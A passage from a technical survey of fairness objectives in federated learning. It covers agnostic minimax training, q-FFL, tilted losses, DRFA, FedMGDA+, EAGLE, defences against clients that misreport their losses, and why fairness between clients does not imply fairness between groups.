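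The loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true label. The expected losses are

L_1 = −log q

L_2 = −½ · log q − ½ · log(1 − q)

In the pooled data, three quarters of the labels are 1, so the pooled loss is smallest at q = 3/4. Client 1's loss is then log(4/3) ≈ 0.29 and client 2's is log(4/√3) ≈ 0.84. The agnostic solution over all mixtures is q = 1/2, where both losses are log 2 ≈ 0.69. Its worst client loss is lower than the pooled solution's by log(2/√3) ≈ 0.14. More data would not reduce this difference, because the calculation already uses the true distributions.

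For any weights λ, the best prediction is q = λ_1 + λ_2 / 2, which gives:

| Weights of clients 1 and 2 | Best q | Loss of client 1 | Loss of client 2 | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1.00 | 0 | infinite | infinite |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

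An adversary that starts from equal weights increases client 2's weight because client 2 has the higher loss. Client 2's loss is still higher when its weight is 0.8, so the weight keeps rising until it reaches 1. At that point the losses are equal, but client 1 has a weight of 0, so deleting its records would leave the solution unchanged.

This example shows that minimax client fairness differs from contribution fairness. The clients hold the same number of records, so pooled training weights them equally. The resulting model leaves client 2 with a loss of 0.84, although 0.69 is possible. Client 1's data has no influence on the model with the smallest worst-client loss. That model also satisfies client parity, so equal losses do not imply that the clients had equal influence.

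The agnostic model raises client 1's loss from 0.29 to 0.69 to lower client 2's from 0.84 to 0.69, and the plain average gets worse. Client 2 gets little practical benefit. If a hospital turned the probabilities into yes-or-no predictions, the pooled model would always predict 1, which is right every time for client 1 and half the time for client 2. The agnostic model gives both labels the same probability. Predictions for client 2 would still be right half the time, because its labels are like fair coin flips, and client 1 would no longer have a perfect predictor.

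Client 2's loss is high because its labels are random, but the agnostic loss treats it the same way as a loss that better training could reduce. One could instead subtract from each client's loss the lowest loss that any model could achieve on that client's data, which is 0 for client 1 and 0.69 for client 2. The larger of these two differences is smallest at q = 0.8, where each client's loss is 0.22 above its minimum. By that standard, the pooled model at q = 0.75 leans slightly too far towards client 2, whereas by the agnostic standard it leans too far towards client 1.

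The conflict also depends on using the same q for both clients. Mohri and colleagues allow models to take the client as an input when the server knows where a record comes from. Such a model could predict 1 for client 1 and 1/2 for client 2. The worst loss would still be 0.69, but client 1's loss would be zero.

### How few records the guarantee may rest on

The example assumes that the true distributions are known. A real federation has only samples, and a model that looks good on the worst mixture of the training data may do worse on new patients. Mohri and colleagues bound this risk. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model and every λ in Λ satisfy

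true loss on λ ≤ training loss on λ + 2 · R(λ) + M · c + M · √( s(λ) / (2n) · log(N_c / δ) )

M is the largest possible loss. R(λ), the weighted Rademacher complexity, measures how well the available models can fit random noise, which is a sign of how easily they overfit. N_c is the number of mixtures needed so that every mixture in Λ is within distance c of at least one of them, where c can be any positive number.

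The most informative term is s(λ), the skewness, which measures how far the mixture is from the data shares:

s(λ) = Σ_k λ_k² / (n_k / n)

The skewness s(λ) is also 1 plus the chi-squared divergence between λ and the data shares, Σ_k (λ_k − n_k / n)² / (n_k / n). With FedAvg's weights, the skewness is 1 and the bound is the usual one for n records. With other weights, n / s(λ) acts as the effective number of records. Equal weights for the three hospitals give a skewness of 1.67, and hence the earlier figure of 600 records. Putting all the weight on Hospital 3 gives a skewness of 10 and an effective number of 100, which is the number of records that hospital has.

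Allowing more mixtures therefore has a statistical cost. The largest skewness in the four sets of mixtures compared earlier is 1, 1.13, 2.92 and 10, equivalent to 1,000, 882, 343 and 100 records. If every mixture is allowed, the maximum is n divided by the size of the smallest client. (Mohri and colleagues print it as 1 divided by that size, which does not match their definition.)

The paper's first experiment is an extreme case. It splits 32,561 census records between two clients, one with the 413 people who have doctorates and the other with everyone else. The maximum skewness is 32,561 / 413 ≈ 79, so the guarantee is about as strong as 413 examples allow. A simpler bound in the appendix handles each client separately. For losses between 0 and 1 and 95 per cent confidence, it allows for a sampling error of 0.067 for people with doctorates and 0.008 for the others, before adding a term for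 model complexity.

According to the conference version, the variance of the weighted loss itself depends on skewness, which also gives a lower bound, so no proof could remove the dependence on skewness entirely. Sun and Wei (2022), in *A Communication-efficient Algorithm with Linear Convergence for Federated Minimax Learning*, extended the upper bound to distributed minimax problems in general.

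With millions of phones, a guarantee for every mixture would depend on the phone with the fewest records. Mohri and colleagues therefore advise grouping similar clients into larger "domains" and applying the agnostic loss to those. For a phone keyboard, the domains could be defined by users' native languages or the apps in which they type. The adversary then has fewer, larger units to choose from, but the loss within each domain is again an average, so a badly served phone in a well-served domain gets no protection.

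### A penalty on lopsided mixtures

The bound also suggests a way to train. Instead of fixing a narrow Λ, the server can let the adversary choose any mixture but charge it for skewness:

minimise over w, maximise over λ: L(w, λ) + γ · ‖w‖ − μ · χ²(λ ‖ data shares)

The term γ · ‖w‖ penalizes large parameters, a standard protection against overfitting. The last term penalizes the adversary for choosing mixtures far from the data shares. The conference version prints this term with a plus sign, which would reward the adversary for choosing such mixtures, but the minus sign fits the derivation.

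For a given model, it is possible to work out the adversary's best reply. Let L̄ be the average of the client losses, weighted by data size. As long as no weight turns negative, the reply is

λ_k = (n_k / n) · (1 + (L_k − L̄) / (2μ))

For Model A, L̄ is 0.29. With μ = 0.5, the weights stay close to the data shares, at about (0.58, 0.31, 0.11). With μ = 0.05, they become (0.42, 0.39, 0.19), which almost doubles Hospital 3's influence. As μ approaches zero, all the weight goes to the worst-served client.

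Substituting these weights into the objective, and leaving out the penalty on large parameters, gives L̄ + V / (4μ), where V is the data-weighted variance of the client losses. In this range, the penalised method therefore minimises the ordinary average loss plus a penalty for uneven losses across clients. For Model A with μ = 0.05, the two terms are 0.29 and 0.0081. A small client with an unusually high loss adds to the variance only in proportion to its share of the data.

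### Later results on how much data is needed

Theorists have since studied the same objective under the name multi-distribution learning. They ask how many examples in total are needed to find a model whose worst error across K distributions is within ε of the best achievable. This number depends on d, the VC dimension of the available models, which measures their flexibility as the largest number of points they can label in every possible way.

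Learning a single distribution takes on the order of d / ε² examples. Learning K distributions from one batch, with enough examples from each, takes K times as many. Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao (2022), in *On-Demand Sampling*, note that the 2019 guarantees cover only this kind of batch. Their method instead draws new examples as needed during training, using the adversary's weights in the same game to choose which distribution to sample. For a finite set of candidate models, this reduces the number of examples by a factor of up to K.

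For infinite sets of models with VC dimension d, Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023) showed in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* that (d + K) / ε² examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors, which matches the known lower bound. Peng (2023), in *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning*, found a nearly identical bound at the same time and concluded that learning from many distributions is no harder than learning from one in terms of the number of examples. If d = 100, K = 20 and ε = 0.05, and we ignore constants and logarithms, one distribution needs 40,000 examples, while twenty need 48,000 with sampling on demand and 800,000 from a single batch.

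Federations may not be able to benefit from this, because the optimal method returns a randomised model, which picks one of several models at random for each prediction. A hospital might reasonably refuse to use such a model to treat patients. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for some problems, learning a single fixed model from the original set again requires on the order of dK / ε² examples.

The method also assumes that every client can supply more data when asked. Phones keep generating text, but a clinic with only 100 eligible patients cannot supply another thousand when the model does badly there. *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao, 2025) reports that the best known methods without follow-up requests still need about dK / ε² examples. When some model in the set makes no errors at any client, three rounds of sampling cut the requirement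 from about dK / ε to d√K / ε, or from 40,000 to roughly 9,000 in the example. When no perfect model exists, about √K rounds are enough to reach the optimal sample size, again ignoring logarithms.

A result from 2026 is less encouraging. Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, consider labels that are wrong with some limited probability. They assume that the same ideal classifier suits every source. With a single source, this kind of noise allows faster learning, from about d / ε examples. With K sources, they prove that one needs at least on the order of

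d / ε + K · min(1 / ε², d / ε)

even if each source may have its own classifier. The second term is the cost of checking. To tell whether a classifier's error at one client is at the unavoidable noise level or ε above it takes about 1 / ε² examples from that client, and examples from other clients do not help. With the same numbers as before, one source needs 2,000 examples and twenty need 10,000. Learning each source separately would take 40,000.

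Hanashiro and colleagues also study the stricter aim of coming close to each client's own lowest possible error when that error is unknown. This aim resembles the excess-loss standard from the coin example and requires a further K√d / ε, or 4,000, examples. A standard that allows for noisy clients may be fairer than the agnostic loss, but it takes more data to meet.

### The 2019 experiments

Mohri and colleagues tested the agnostic loss on three data sets, small by current standards, each of which they divided into two or three domains. They allowed every mixture of the domains and compared the results with those from training on the pooled data.

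The first used the census records, known as the Adult data set, and a logistic regression model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The figures are percentages of correct predictions on test data, averaged over 50 runs.

| Training | Everyone | Doctorate | No doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only on people with a doctorate | 53.4 | 73.6 | 53.1 |
| Only on people without a doctorate | 82.2 | 69.5 | 82.3 |
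| Pooled | 82.1 | 69.6 | 82.2 |
| Agnostic | 80.1 | 71.5 | 80.2 |

The pooled model is almost the same as the model trained only on people without doctorates. Agnostic training raised accuracy for people with doctorates, the worse-served domain, from 69.6 to 71.5 per cent, about halfway to the accuracy of a model trained for that domain alone. Overall accuracy fell from 82.1 to 80.1 per cent. In a population with the same make-up as the training data, these changes would mean about 8 more correct predictions for the 413 people with doctorates and about 650 fewer for the 32,148 others. The accuracy gap between the domains narrowed from 12.6 to 8.7 percentage points. A gap can remain because training compares losses, and equal losses do not guarantee equal accuracy.

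The second experiment used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothes. Mohri and colleagues kept the three types that a simple classifier found hardest (shirts, pullovers and T-shirts or tops) and made each type a domain. Agnostic training raised accuracy on shirts, the worst domain, from 71.2 to 74.5 per cent, and overall accuracy rose slightly, from 81.8 to 82.3 per cent. Accuracy on T-shirts fell from 86.2 to 84.9 per cent, and accuracy on pullovers hardly changed. But the shirt results varied widely between runs, by ±7.8 points with pooled training and ±6.0 with agnostic training. The set-up is also unlike most federations, since each domain contains only one label.

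For the third test, they combined about 300,000 short sentences of film dialogue with about 50,000 longer sentences from documents, and trained a neural network to predict words. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. The convergence proof does not cover this network, but the algorithm still lowered the worst perplexity, which was on documents, from 97.0 to 86.3. A model trained only on documents scored 84.0. Perplexity rose from 62.5 to 78.5 on dialogue and from 68.2 to 80.0 overall. Mohri and colleagues give no range for repeated runs of this test.

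In all three experiments, the method improved results for the worst domain, as intended, but in two of them it clearly worsened the average. The experiments do not establish how the method performs across real clients with separate data, because each one simulates a federation by dividing a data set. They also provide little evidence about "good-intent fairness", the paper's name for applying the method to sensitive groups. None of them divides the data by a sensitive attribute, although the Adult records include sex and race.

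## Objectives between the average client and the worst client

Most methods that followed agnostic federated learning either let the server choose a point between the average and the worst client, or keep the worst-case aim and make it practical for more clients. Some more recent papers question whether clients' losses are comparable at all.

### q-FFL

Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, borrowed an idea from wireless networks, where one parameter sets how strongly an operator favours users with poor service. Their objective, q-fair federated learning or q-FFL, raises each client's loss to a power:

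minimise over w: Σ_k p_k · L_k(w)^(q+1) / (q + 1)

Here p_k is the client's base weight, usually n_k / n, and q is zero or more. With q = 0, this is FedAvg's objective. As q grows, the largest loss makes up almost the whole sum, and the objective approaches minimax client fairness.

The gradient of this sum is Σ_k p_k · L_k^q · ∇L_k, so a client's effective weight is proportional to p_k · L_k^q. Three clients of equal size with losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 have these weights:

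| q | Client with loss 0.2 | Client with loss 0.4 | Client with loss 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

The losses determine the weights during training, so there is no separate adversary. A client keeps some weight as long as its loss is above zero, whereas the agnostic equilibrium can give a client zero weight.

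The effect of a given q depends on the problem. For the three hospitals, with base weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, Model A (the lowest average loss) still has the best objective value at q = 8, but Model C (the lowest maximum loss) has the best value at q = 9. Li and colleagues chose values of q between 0.001 and 5 for their main experiments. They suggest training with several values and comparing the resulting models on validation data.

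Ordinary local training does not fit this objective, because a power of the client loss is no longer an average over records. A step size that works for one q may also be too large for another. Li and colleagues' algorithm, q-FedAvg, deals with both problems:

1. Each selected client trains on its own data, as in FedAvg, and computes how far its parameters moved.
2. It multiplies this change by L_k^q, where L_k is its loss on the model it received. It sends the result along with an estimate of how sharply its powered loss curves.
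3. The server divides the sum of the changes by the sum of the curvature estimates and updates the model by that amount.

The curvature estimates let the server tune the step size once, at q = 0, and reuse it for other values of q. Li and colleagues derived the curvature formula for single gradient steps, and they call the local training a heuristic.

They tested q-FFL on artificial data, readings from a network of vehicle sensors, tweets labelled by sentiment, and lines from Shakespeare's plays. Accuracy is in per cent, and the variance is across clients.

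| Data | q | Average accuracy | Worst tenth of clients | Best tenth of clients | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 0 | 80.8 | 18.8 | 100.0 | 724 |
| Artificial | 1 | 79.0 | 31.1 | 100.0 | 472 |
| Vehicle sensors | 0 | 87.3 | 43.0 | 95.7 | 291 |
| Vehicle sensors | 5 | 87.7 | 69.9 | 94.0 | 48 |
| Tweets | 0 | 65.1 | 15.9 | 100.0 | 697 |
| Tweets | 1 | 66.5 | 23.0 | 100.0 | 509 |
| Shakespeare | 0 | 51.1 | 39.7 | 72.9 | 82 |
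| Shakespeare | 0.001 | 52.1 | 42.1 | 69.0 | 54 |

The paper's main result is that the variance fell by 45 per cent on average. Much of this comes from the vehicle data, where it fell by 84 per cent, compared with 27 to 35 per cent on the other datasets. Average accuracy hardly fell, except on the synthetic data, where it dropped by 1.8 points.

Li and colleagues also compared q-FFL with sampling all clients equally, which comes close to contribution fairness. Equal sampling tended to give more uniform accuracy on the training data, but q-FFL tended to give more uniform accuracy on the test data. Their explanation is that fixed equal weights lead to overfitting on clients with very few records, whereas q-FFL reduces a client's weight once its loss is low.

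Accuracy was higher with q-FFL than with agnostic training for people with doctorates in the Adult data (74.4 per cent against 73.0) and for shirts in Fashion-MNIST (74.7 against 71.4). This is odd, since agnostic training directly optimises the worst result. But both differences are smaller than the variation between agnostic runs (±2.2 and ±4.2 points), so they show at most that the softer objective can be easier to optimise.

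### Tilted losses

Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, replace the power with an exponential. Their method, TERM, applies to individual records or to groups of records. If each client is a group and all have equal base weight, it minimises

(1/t) · log( (1/K) · Σ_k e^(t · L_k(w)) )

The number t is called the tilt. As t approaches zero, the objective becomes the plain average of the client losses, and as t grows, it approaches the largest loss. A negative t gives more weight to the clients with the lowest losses. The effective weights are proportional to e^(t · L_k). For losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, t = 2 gives weights of 0.17, 0.26 and 0.57, close to those of q-FFL at q = 1.

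Weights in q-FFL depend on the ratios between losses, while tilted weights depend on the differences. If all three losses rise by 1, the tilted weights stay the same, but the weights for q = 1 flatten to 0.27, 0.32 and 0.41. The agnostic game also yields the tilted loss if the adversary may choose any mixture but faces a penalty for moving away from equal weights, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of chi-squared.

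For a class of models that includes linear and logistic regression, Li and colleagues prove that raising a positive t never increases the largest loss of the model that minimizes the tilted objective, and never decreases its average loss. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2021) relates the same objective to measures of tail risk, which concern the worst few per cent of losses and not only the single worst.

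Negative tilts instead reduce the influence of bad records. In an image classification test where 80 per cent of the training labels were noisy, ordinary training reached 28.4 per cent accuracy and TERM with t = −2 reached 45.5 per cent. TERM can combine a positive tilt across groups with a negative tilt within each group, to help weak groups while discounting their outliers. *FedTilt* (2025) applies this combination to federated learning. In a toy example with two clients and artificial outliers, it gave both clients similarly high accuracy.

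### Fewer rounds and larger domains

Deng, Kamani and Mahdavi (2021), in *Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging* (DRFA), keep the agnostic objective and change how often the server and clients communicate. In DRFA, the server samples clients with probabilities λ, and each takes τ local steps. The server averages their final models to get the next global model. It also averages their models from one randomly chosen local step and sends this snapshot to a fresh random set of clients, which report their losses on it. The server uses these losses to update λ once for all τ steps. The snapshot gives an unbiased but noisy estimate of the losses over those steps.

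For convex losses, Deng and colleagues prove that DRFA needs about T^(3/4) communication rounds for T steps instead of T, but its error bound shrinks as 1/T^(3/8) instead of 1/√T. Ignoring constants, 10,000 steps would take 1,000 rounds instead of 10,000, but the error bound would be 0.032 instead of 0.010. Reaching 0.010 would take DRFA about 215,000 steps and 10,000 rounds, so under these rates it saves no rounds at equal accuracy. Keeping τ, the number of local steps per round, fixed as T grows restores the 1/√T rate and reduces the number of rounds by a constant factor.

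The practical evidence is better. When each of ten clients held one type of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, DRFA reached 50 per cent accuracy on the worst type in fewer rounds than agnostic training or q-FedAvg. FedAvg had still not reached that accuracy after 300 rounds. Deng and colleagues also prove convergence for non-convex losses, at a slower rate, which the 2019 analysis did not cover.

A client's records are only a sample of the cases it will see. *Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data* therefore lets the adversary choose the mixture and also shift each client's distribution within a set distance of its data. The supporting experiment simulates market-demand prediction.

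*Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* follows the earlier advice to protect a few large domains instead of every phone. Each client reports its loss and number of records for every domain. The server multiplies each domain's weight by an exponential of its average loss, then rescales the weights to sum to one. With c clients and p domains, this adds 4cp numbers to the communication in each round. For 500 clients and three domains, that is 6,000 numbers, compared with a billion for sending a million-parameter model to the clients and back. Encryption can hide individual reports and reveal only their totals to the server.

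Google researchers tried the method on Spanish keyboards, with about 1.5 million phones and 141 million sentences. The table gives perplexity, where lower is better.

| Training | Argentina | Other Latin American countries | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg on all phones | 56.0 | 50.5 | 44.2 |
| FedAvg on Argentine phones only | 55.0 | 62.2 | 52.8 |
| Agnostic | 53.4 | 60.6 | 52.2 |

The agnostic model was the best of the three for Argentina, which had the highest perplexity under ordinary training. But the largest perplexity for any country rose from 56.0 under ordinary training to 60.6 under agnostic training, so ordinary training did better by the minimax standard. Accuracy under ordinary training was lowest in the United States, rather than Argentina, at 10.5 per cent, and agnostic training lowered it to 9.6 per cent.

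The method worked better on handwritten characters from two groups of writers, high-school students and census workers. Accuracy rose from 82.6 to 85.7 per cent for the students and fell from 86.3 to 84.9 per cent for the census workers. On posts from the programming forum Stack Overflow, the gap in perplexity between questions and answers almost disappeared, mainly because perplexity for questions worsened from 43.4 to 52.7. Perplexity for answers improved from 53.1 to 51.9.

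### Lowering every participant's loss

*FedMGDA+* (Hu, Shaloudegi and colleagues, 2020) avoids trading one client's loss against another's. In each round, the server looks for a direction that reduces every participating client's loss. It finds the mixture weights that make the weighted sum of the clients' gradients as short as possible, and steps against that sum. If two clients have gradients (2, 0) and (0, 1), the weights are 0.2 and 0.8 and the sum is (0.4, 0.8). A small step against this sum lowers both losses at the same rate.

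Training stops when no such direction exists, which happens at any point where helping one client would hurt another. There may be many such points. In the earlier example of a constant label and a fair coin, every prediction q between 1/2 and 1 is one, so the method would stop wherever in that range it started, even if the worst-served client was doing badly. The method prevents training from making any client worse off, but it does not determine how the benefits of the final model should be divided.

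The server can also limit how far the weights move from a chosen starting set. A limit of zero gives the FedAvg weights. The protection against rising losses depends on accurate gradients and small steps. In experiments with image data, the share of participants whose loss did not rise approached 100 per cent only when clients used all their data in each step and the step size shrank over time.

### When some clients' tasks are harder

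Equal losses are a poor target if some clients have harder tasks, as in the coin example. Erraji, Perrot and Bellet (2026), in *Loss Gap Parity for Fairness in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, state the objection precisely. Let L_k* be the lowest loss that any available model can achieve on client k's data. If a model has the same loss on every client, that loss cannot be lower than the largest L_k*. Clients with easier tasks must then give up accuracy. Erraji and colleagues propose to equalise each client's loss gap instead:

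r_k(w) = L_k(w) − L_k*

A model satisfies ε-loss gap parity if the variance of the clients' loss gaps is at most ε. They credit the idea to FOCUS, a 2023 method that trains separate models for clusters of clients.

Their own method, EAGLE, trains a single model and adds a penalty for uneven gaps to the average loss. Before training, each client fits the best model it can on its own data and records that model's loss on held-out records as its estimate of L_k*. In each round, it reports the current gap, and the server computes the client's weight for the next round:

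weight_k = 1 + (4ρ / (K − 1)) · Σ_{j≠k} (r_k − r_j)

The number ρ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the clients with losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 could achieve losses of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.75. Their gaps are 0.10, 0.10 and 0.05. With ρ = 1, the weights are 1.1, 1.1 and 0.8, so the client with the highest loss gets the least weight, whereas q-FFL gives it the most. With ρ above 5, that client's weight becomes negative, and training makes the model worse for it.

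This can happen to every client at once. Erraji and colleagues divided images of digits among five clients, with shares of ambiguous images ranging from none to all. A negative gap means the shared model does better than the client's own model.

| Method | Largest gap | Smallest gap | Accuracy | Variance of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | −0.083 | −0.877 | 88.9% | 0.081 |
| Agnostic | −0.016 | −0.822 | 88.2% | 0.083 |
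| EAGLE, ρ = 0.3 | −0.099 | −0.896 | 89.7% | 0.086 |
| EAGLE, ρ = 1 | −0.002 | −0.506 | 84.3% | 0.034 |
| EAGLE, ρ = 3 | 0.322 | 0.140 | 81.8% | 0.005 |

With ρ = 3, the gaps were nearly equal, but every client would have done better with its own model. With ρ = 0.3, accuracy and the largest gap both improved slightly, but the gaps were no more equal than under FedAvg. When handwritten characters were split very unevenly among ten clients, ρ = 1 reduced the variance of the gaps from 0.033 to 0.020, while accuracy fell from 69.2 to 68.7 per cent. The largest gap fell from 0.106 to 0.073, but it varied by more than 0.1 between runs.

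The target also depends on an estimate of L_k*, which is hardest to make for the clients most in need. A clinic with 100 patients may train a poor model of its own, which makes its L_k* look high and its gap small. EAGLE would then treat a shortage of data as a hard task and give the clinic less weight. Erraji and colleagues acknowledge that reliable estimates require enough data at each client, and that the method needs every client to stay available throughout training. Hospitals are more likely than phones to meet both conditions.

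### Bad data and bad faith

Any method that gives more weight to high losses rewards a client for having one. Hu and colleagues point out that a malicious client can add a constant to its reported loss and take over agnostic training. For example, if three clients have losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, the first can appear to be the worst off by reporting 1.2 while the other two report honestly.

| Objective | False reporter's weight if honest | False reporter's weight after lying | Weight of the client with loss 0.8 if all are honest |
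|---|---|---|---|
| Average (q = 0) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| q-FFL, q = 1 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| q-FFL, q = 2 | 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Agnostic, each weight within 0.1 of one third | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Agnostic, every mixture | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A moderate q or a narrower set of mixtures limits the damage, but it also limits the help available to an honest client with a high loss, as the last column shows. Deng and colleagues' variant DRFA-Prox has the same tradeoff, since it penalises extreme mixture weights, partly to guard against false reports.

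Hu and colleagues tested the attack on the Adult data by inflating the loss for the domain of people with doctorates. Agnostic training and q-FedAvg were slightly more accurate than FedMGDA+ without the attack, but under attack their accuracy fell close to that of a model trained only on people with doctorates. FedMGDA+ was unaffected because it uses only gradients, and adding a constant to the loss does not change them. It also scales every client's gradient to the same length, so multiplying the loss does not help an attacker either.

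The problem can arise even when every client is honest. *FedPCA* (2025) compares clients with rare data and clients with wrong labels. Both have higher losses than ordinary clients, so the clinic with rare patients would look much like a hospital whose staff had mislabelled its records. Fair weighting therefore gives both more influence, and filters that remove high-loss clients exclude both.

The usual defence is robust aggregation, in which the server discards or shrinks updates that look unlike the rest. According to Salazar and colleagues, such filters can exclude honest clients with statistically rare data, which particularly affects minority groups. Taik and colleagues note that a wrongly flagged client may lose its reputation, payments and place in future training. They argue that designers should ask whether excluding an honest client does more harm than missing an attacker. *A Field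 Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) explains that encrypting individual updates for privacy often prevents the server from screening them.

*FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is designed to screen updates without penalising clients for high losses. In q-FFL, the server may receive only the product of a client's update and the client's loss raised to the power q, so a large product could come from an honest client with a high loss or from an attacker. FUSE uses a small trusted set of labelled examples to calculate how the model would change if it trained on each class separately. It then tries to reconstruct each client's update as a mixture of those changes. An update fails the screening if the mixture it requires is implausibly large or if no mixture fits it well.

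Sun and colleagues tested FUSE against seven kinds of attack, with ten honest clients and four attackers in each round. On a standard set of colour photographs, its accuracy under the most damaging attack was 73.9 per cent, compared with 43.8 per cent for the best alternative. Across four data sets, FUSE rejected between 0 and 9.7 per cent of the updates from honest clients with high losses. Without attacks, its accuracy was 1.2 to 2.6 percentage points lower than the best alternative's on three data sets and slightly higher on the fourth.

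The theory behind FUSE assumes that honest clients differ only in how common each class is, and that examples of a given class look alike across clients. A clinic whose disease is missing from the trusted set breaks this assumption. Its honest update may not fit any mixture of the known classes, so the filter could reject it as it would an attack.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Ditto*, argue that much of the conflict comes from requiring one model for everyone. In Ditto, each client also trains its own model v_k, with a penalty for moving away from the shared model w*:

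minimise over v_k: L_k(v_k) + (κ/2) · ‖v_k − w*‖²

A small κ lets a client's model move away from a corrupted shared model, and a large κ keeps it close to what was learned from the other clients. Across the data sets and attacks tested, Ditto was about 6 percentage points more accurate on average than the strongest robust method, and it reduced the variance of accuracy across honest clients by about 10 per cent compared with fair methods. The clinic could keep a model suited to its patients even if the server filtered out its updates, but with only 100 patients it would still rely mostly on the shared model.

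### What each method equalises

Most of these methods do not use the sensitive attributes of people in the records unless someone defines the domains or groups by those attributes.

| Method | What it equalises or protects | Does it use sensitive attributes? |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | The weight of each record | No |
| Equal client weights | The weight of each client | No |
| Agnostic federated learning and DRFA | The client with the largest loss | Only if sensitive groups replace clients |
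| Agnostic federated averaging | The domain with the largest loss | Only if they define the domains |
| q-FFL | Client losses, more strongly as q rises | No |
| TERM with a positive tilt | Losses of records, clients or other groups, more strongly as t rises | Only if they define the groups |
| FedMGDA+ | Each participating client, against a rise in its loss during a round | No |
| EAGLE | Each client's gap to its own attainable loss | No |

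## Why fairness between clients does not imply fairness between groups

Most client-fairness methods ignore sensitive attributes, but they may seem to protect sensitive groups anyway. The argument has two premises:

1. Every person in the federation's data belongs to some client.
2. The model serves every client equally well.

A model can be fair between clients and still serve some sensitive groups worse than others, because a client's loss is an average over its people. A hospital's average loss can be low even when a minority of its patients get poor predictions, and this can happen at every hospital.

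Taik and colleagues give the example of banks that train a shared fraud detector. The model could work equally well for every bank and still make more mistakes about some groups of customers than about others at each one. *GLOCALFAIR* (Meerza, Liu and colleagues, 2024) makes the same criticism of client-fairness methods in general. *FairFedMed* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "site fairness" from group fairness for hospitals.

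Inferring fairness between groups from fairness between clients is an example of the ecological fallacy, which means drawing conclusions about individuals from averages over the places where they live. Researchers have known about the fallacy since 1950, according to *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (Kuriwaki and McCartan, 2026). It still matters in American voting-rights cases, where experts use the results of whole districts to estimate how racial groups voted.

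### The same mix at every client

Suppose two clients have 1,000 people each, and both have the following results:

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Wrong predictions | 40 | 50 | 90 |
| Error | 5% | 25% | 9% |

Both clients have an error of 9 per cent, so client parity holds exactly. Yet the model is wrong five times as often for members of group B as for everyone else. They make up a fifth of the people but receive more than half of the errors.

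Changing the clients' weights cannot help. If the first client has weight λ and the second has 1 − λ, group B's weight in the mixture is

0.2 · λ + 0.2 · (1 − λ) = 0.2

FedAvg, equal client weights, q-FFL and agnostic training therefore all train on a mixture that is 80 per cent group A. Erraji and colleagues propose loss gap parity as a replacement for equal losses, but it does not help either. If the two clients' data follow the same distribution, their lowest attainable losses are equal, and so are their gaps.

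The client errors alone are compatible with a wide range of error rates for group B. If all 90 mistakes at a client concerned its 200 members of group B, that group's error would be 45 per cent, and if none did, it would be zero. This calculation is an instance of the "method of bounds", which dates from 1953 and which *Monotone Ecological Inference* (Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues, 2025) uses as a starting point. The smaller the group, the less the client's average limits its error. If a group makes up 9 per cent or less of every client, all predictions for its members could be wrong while every client had an error of 9 per cent.

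### Comparing clients shrinks the gap between groups

If the clients have different mixes of people, a gap between groups can show up as a gap between clients. For two groups, we can calculate how much of it does. Assume, as before, that each group's data look alike at every client, and let p_k be group B's share of client k. The earlier formula for the client loss then becomes

L_k = (1 − p_k) · r_A + p_k · r_B = r_A + p_k · (r_B − r_A)

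Subtracting one client's loss from another's removes the first term:

L_1 − L_2 = (p_1 − p_2) · (r_B − r_A)

The gap in loss between two clients is the difference in their share of one group times the gap in loss between the groups. In the three-hospital example, older patients make up 60 per cent of Hospital 3 and 20 per cent of Hospital 1, and the loss is 0.5 for older patients and 0.2 for the others. The gap between the two hospitals is therefore 0.4 · 0.3 = 0.12, which matches their losses of 0.38 and 0.26.

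A difference in composition is usually well below 100 percentage points, so the gap between clients is smaller than the gap between groups. With a 20-point gap in error between the groups, the clients differ as follows:

| Difference in group B's share | Gap between clients |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 0 points |
| 5 points | 1 point |
| 20 points | 4 points |
| 40 points | 8 points |
| 100 points | 20 points |

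If parity between clients were exact, the groups would also have to be equal in every row but the first. In practice, parity is approximate, and a federation that ignored 1-point differences between clients could miss a 20-point gap between groups.

*Noise-tolerant fair classification* (Lamy, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) derives the same scaling for a different problem, in which some people's sensitive attribute is recorded wrongly. Suppose a fraction α of the people recorded as group B belong to group A, and a fraction β of those recorded as group A belong to group B. The gap between the recorded groups is 1 − α − β times the true gap, so keeping the true gap below τ requires keeping the recorded gap below τ · (1 − α − β).

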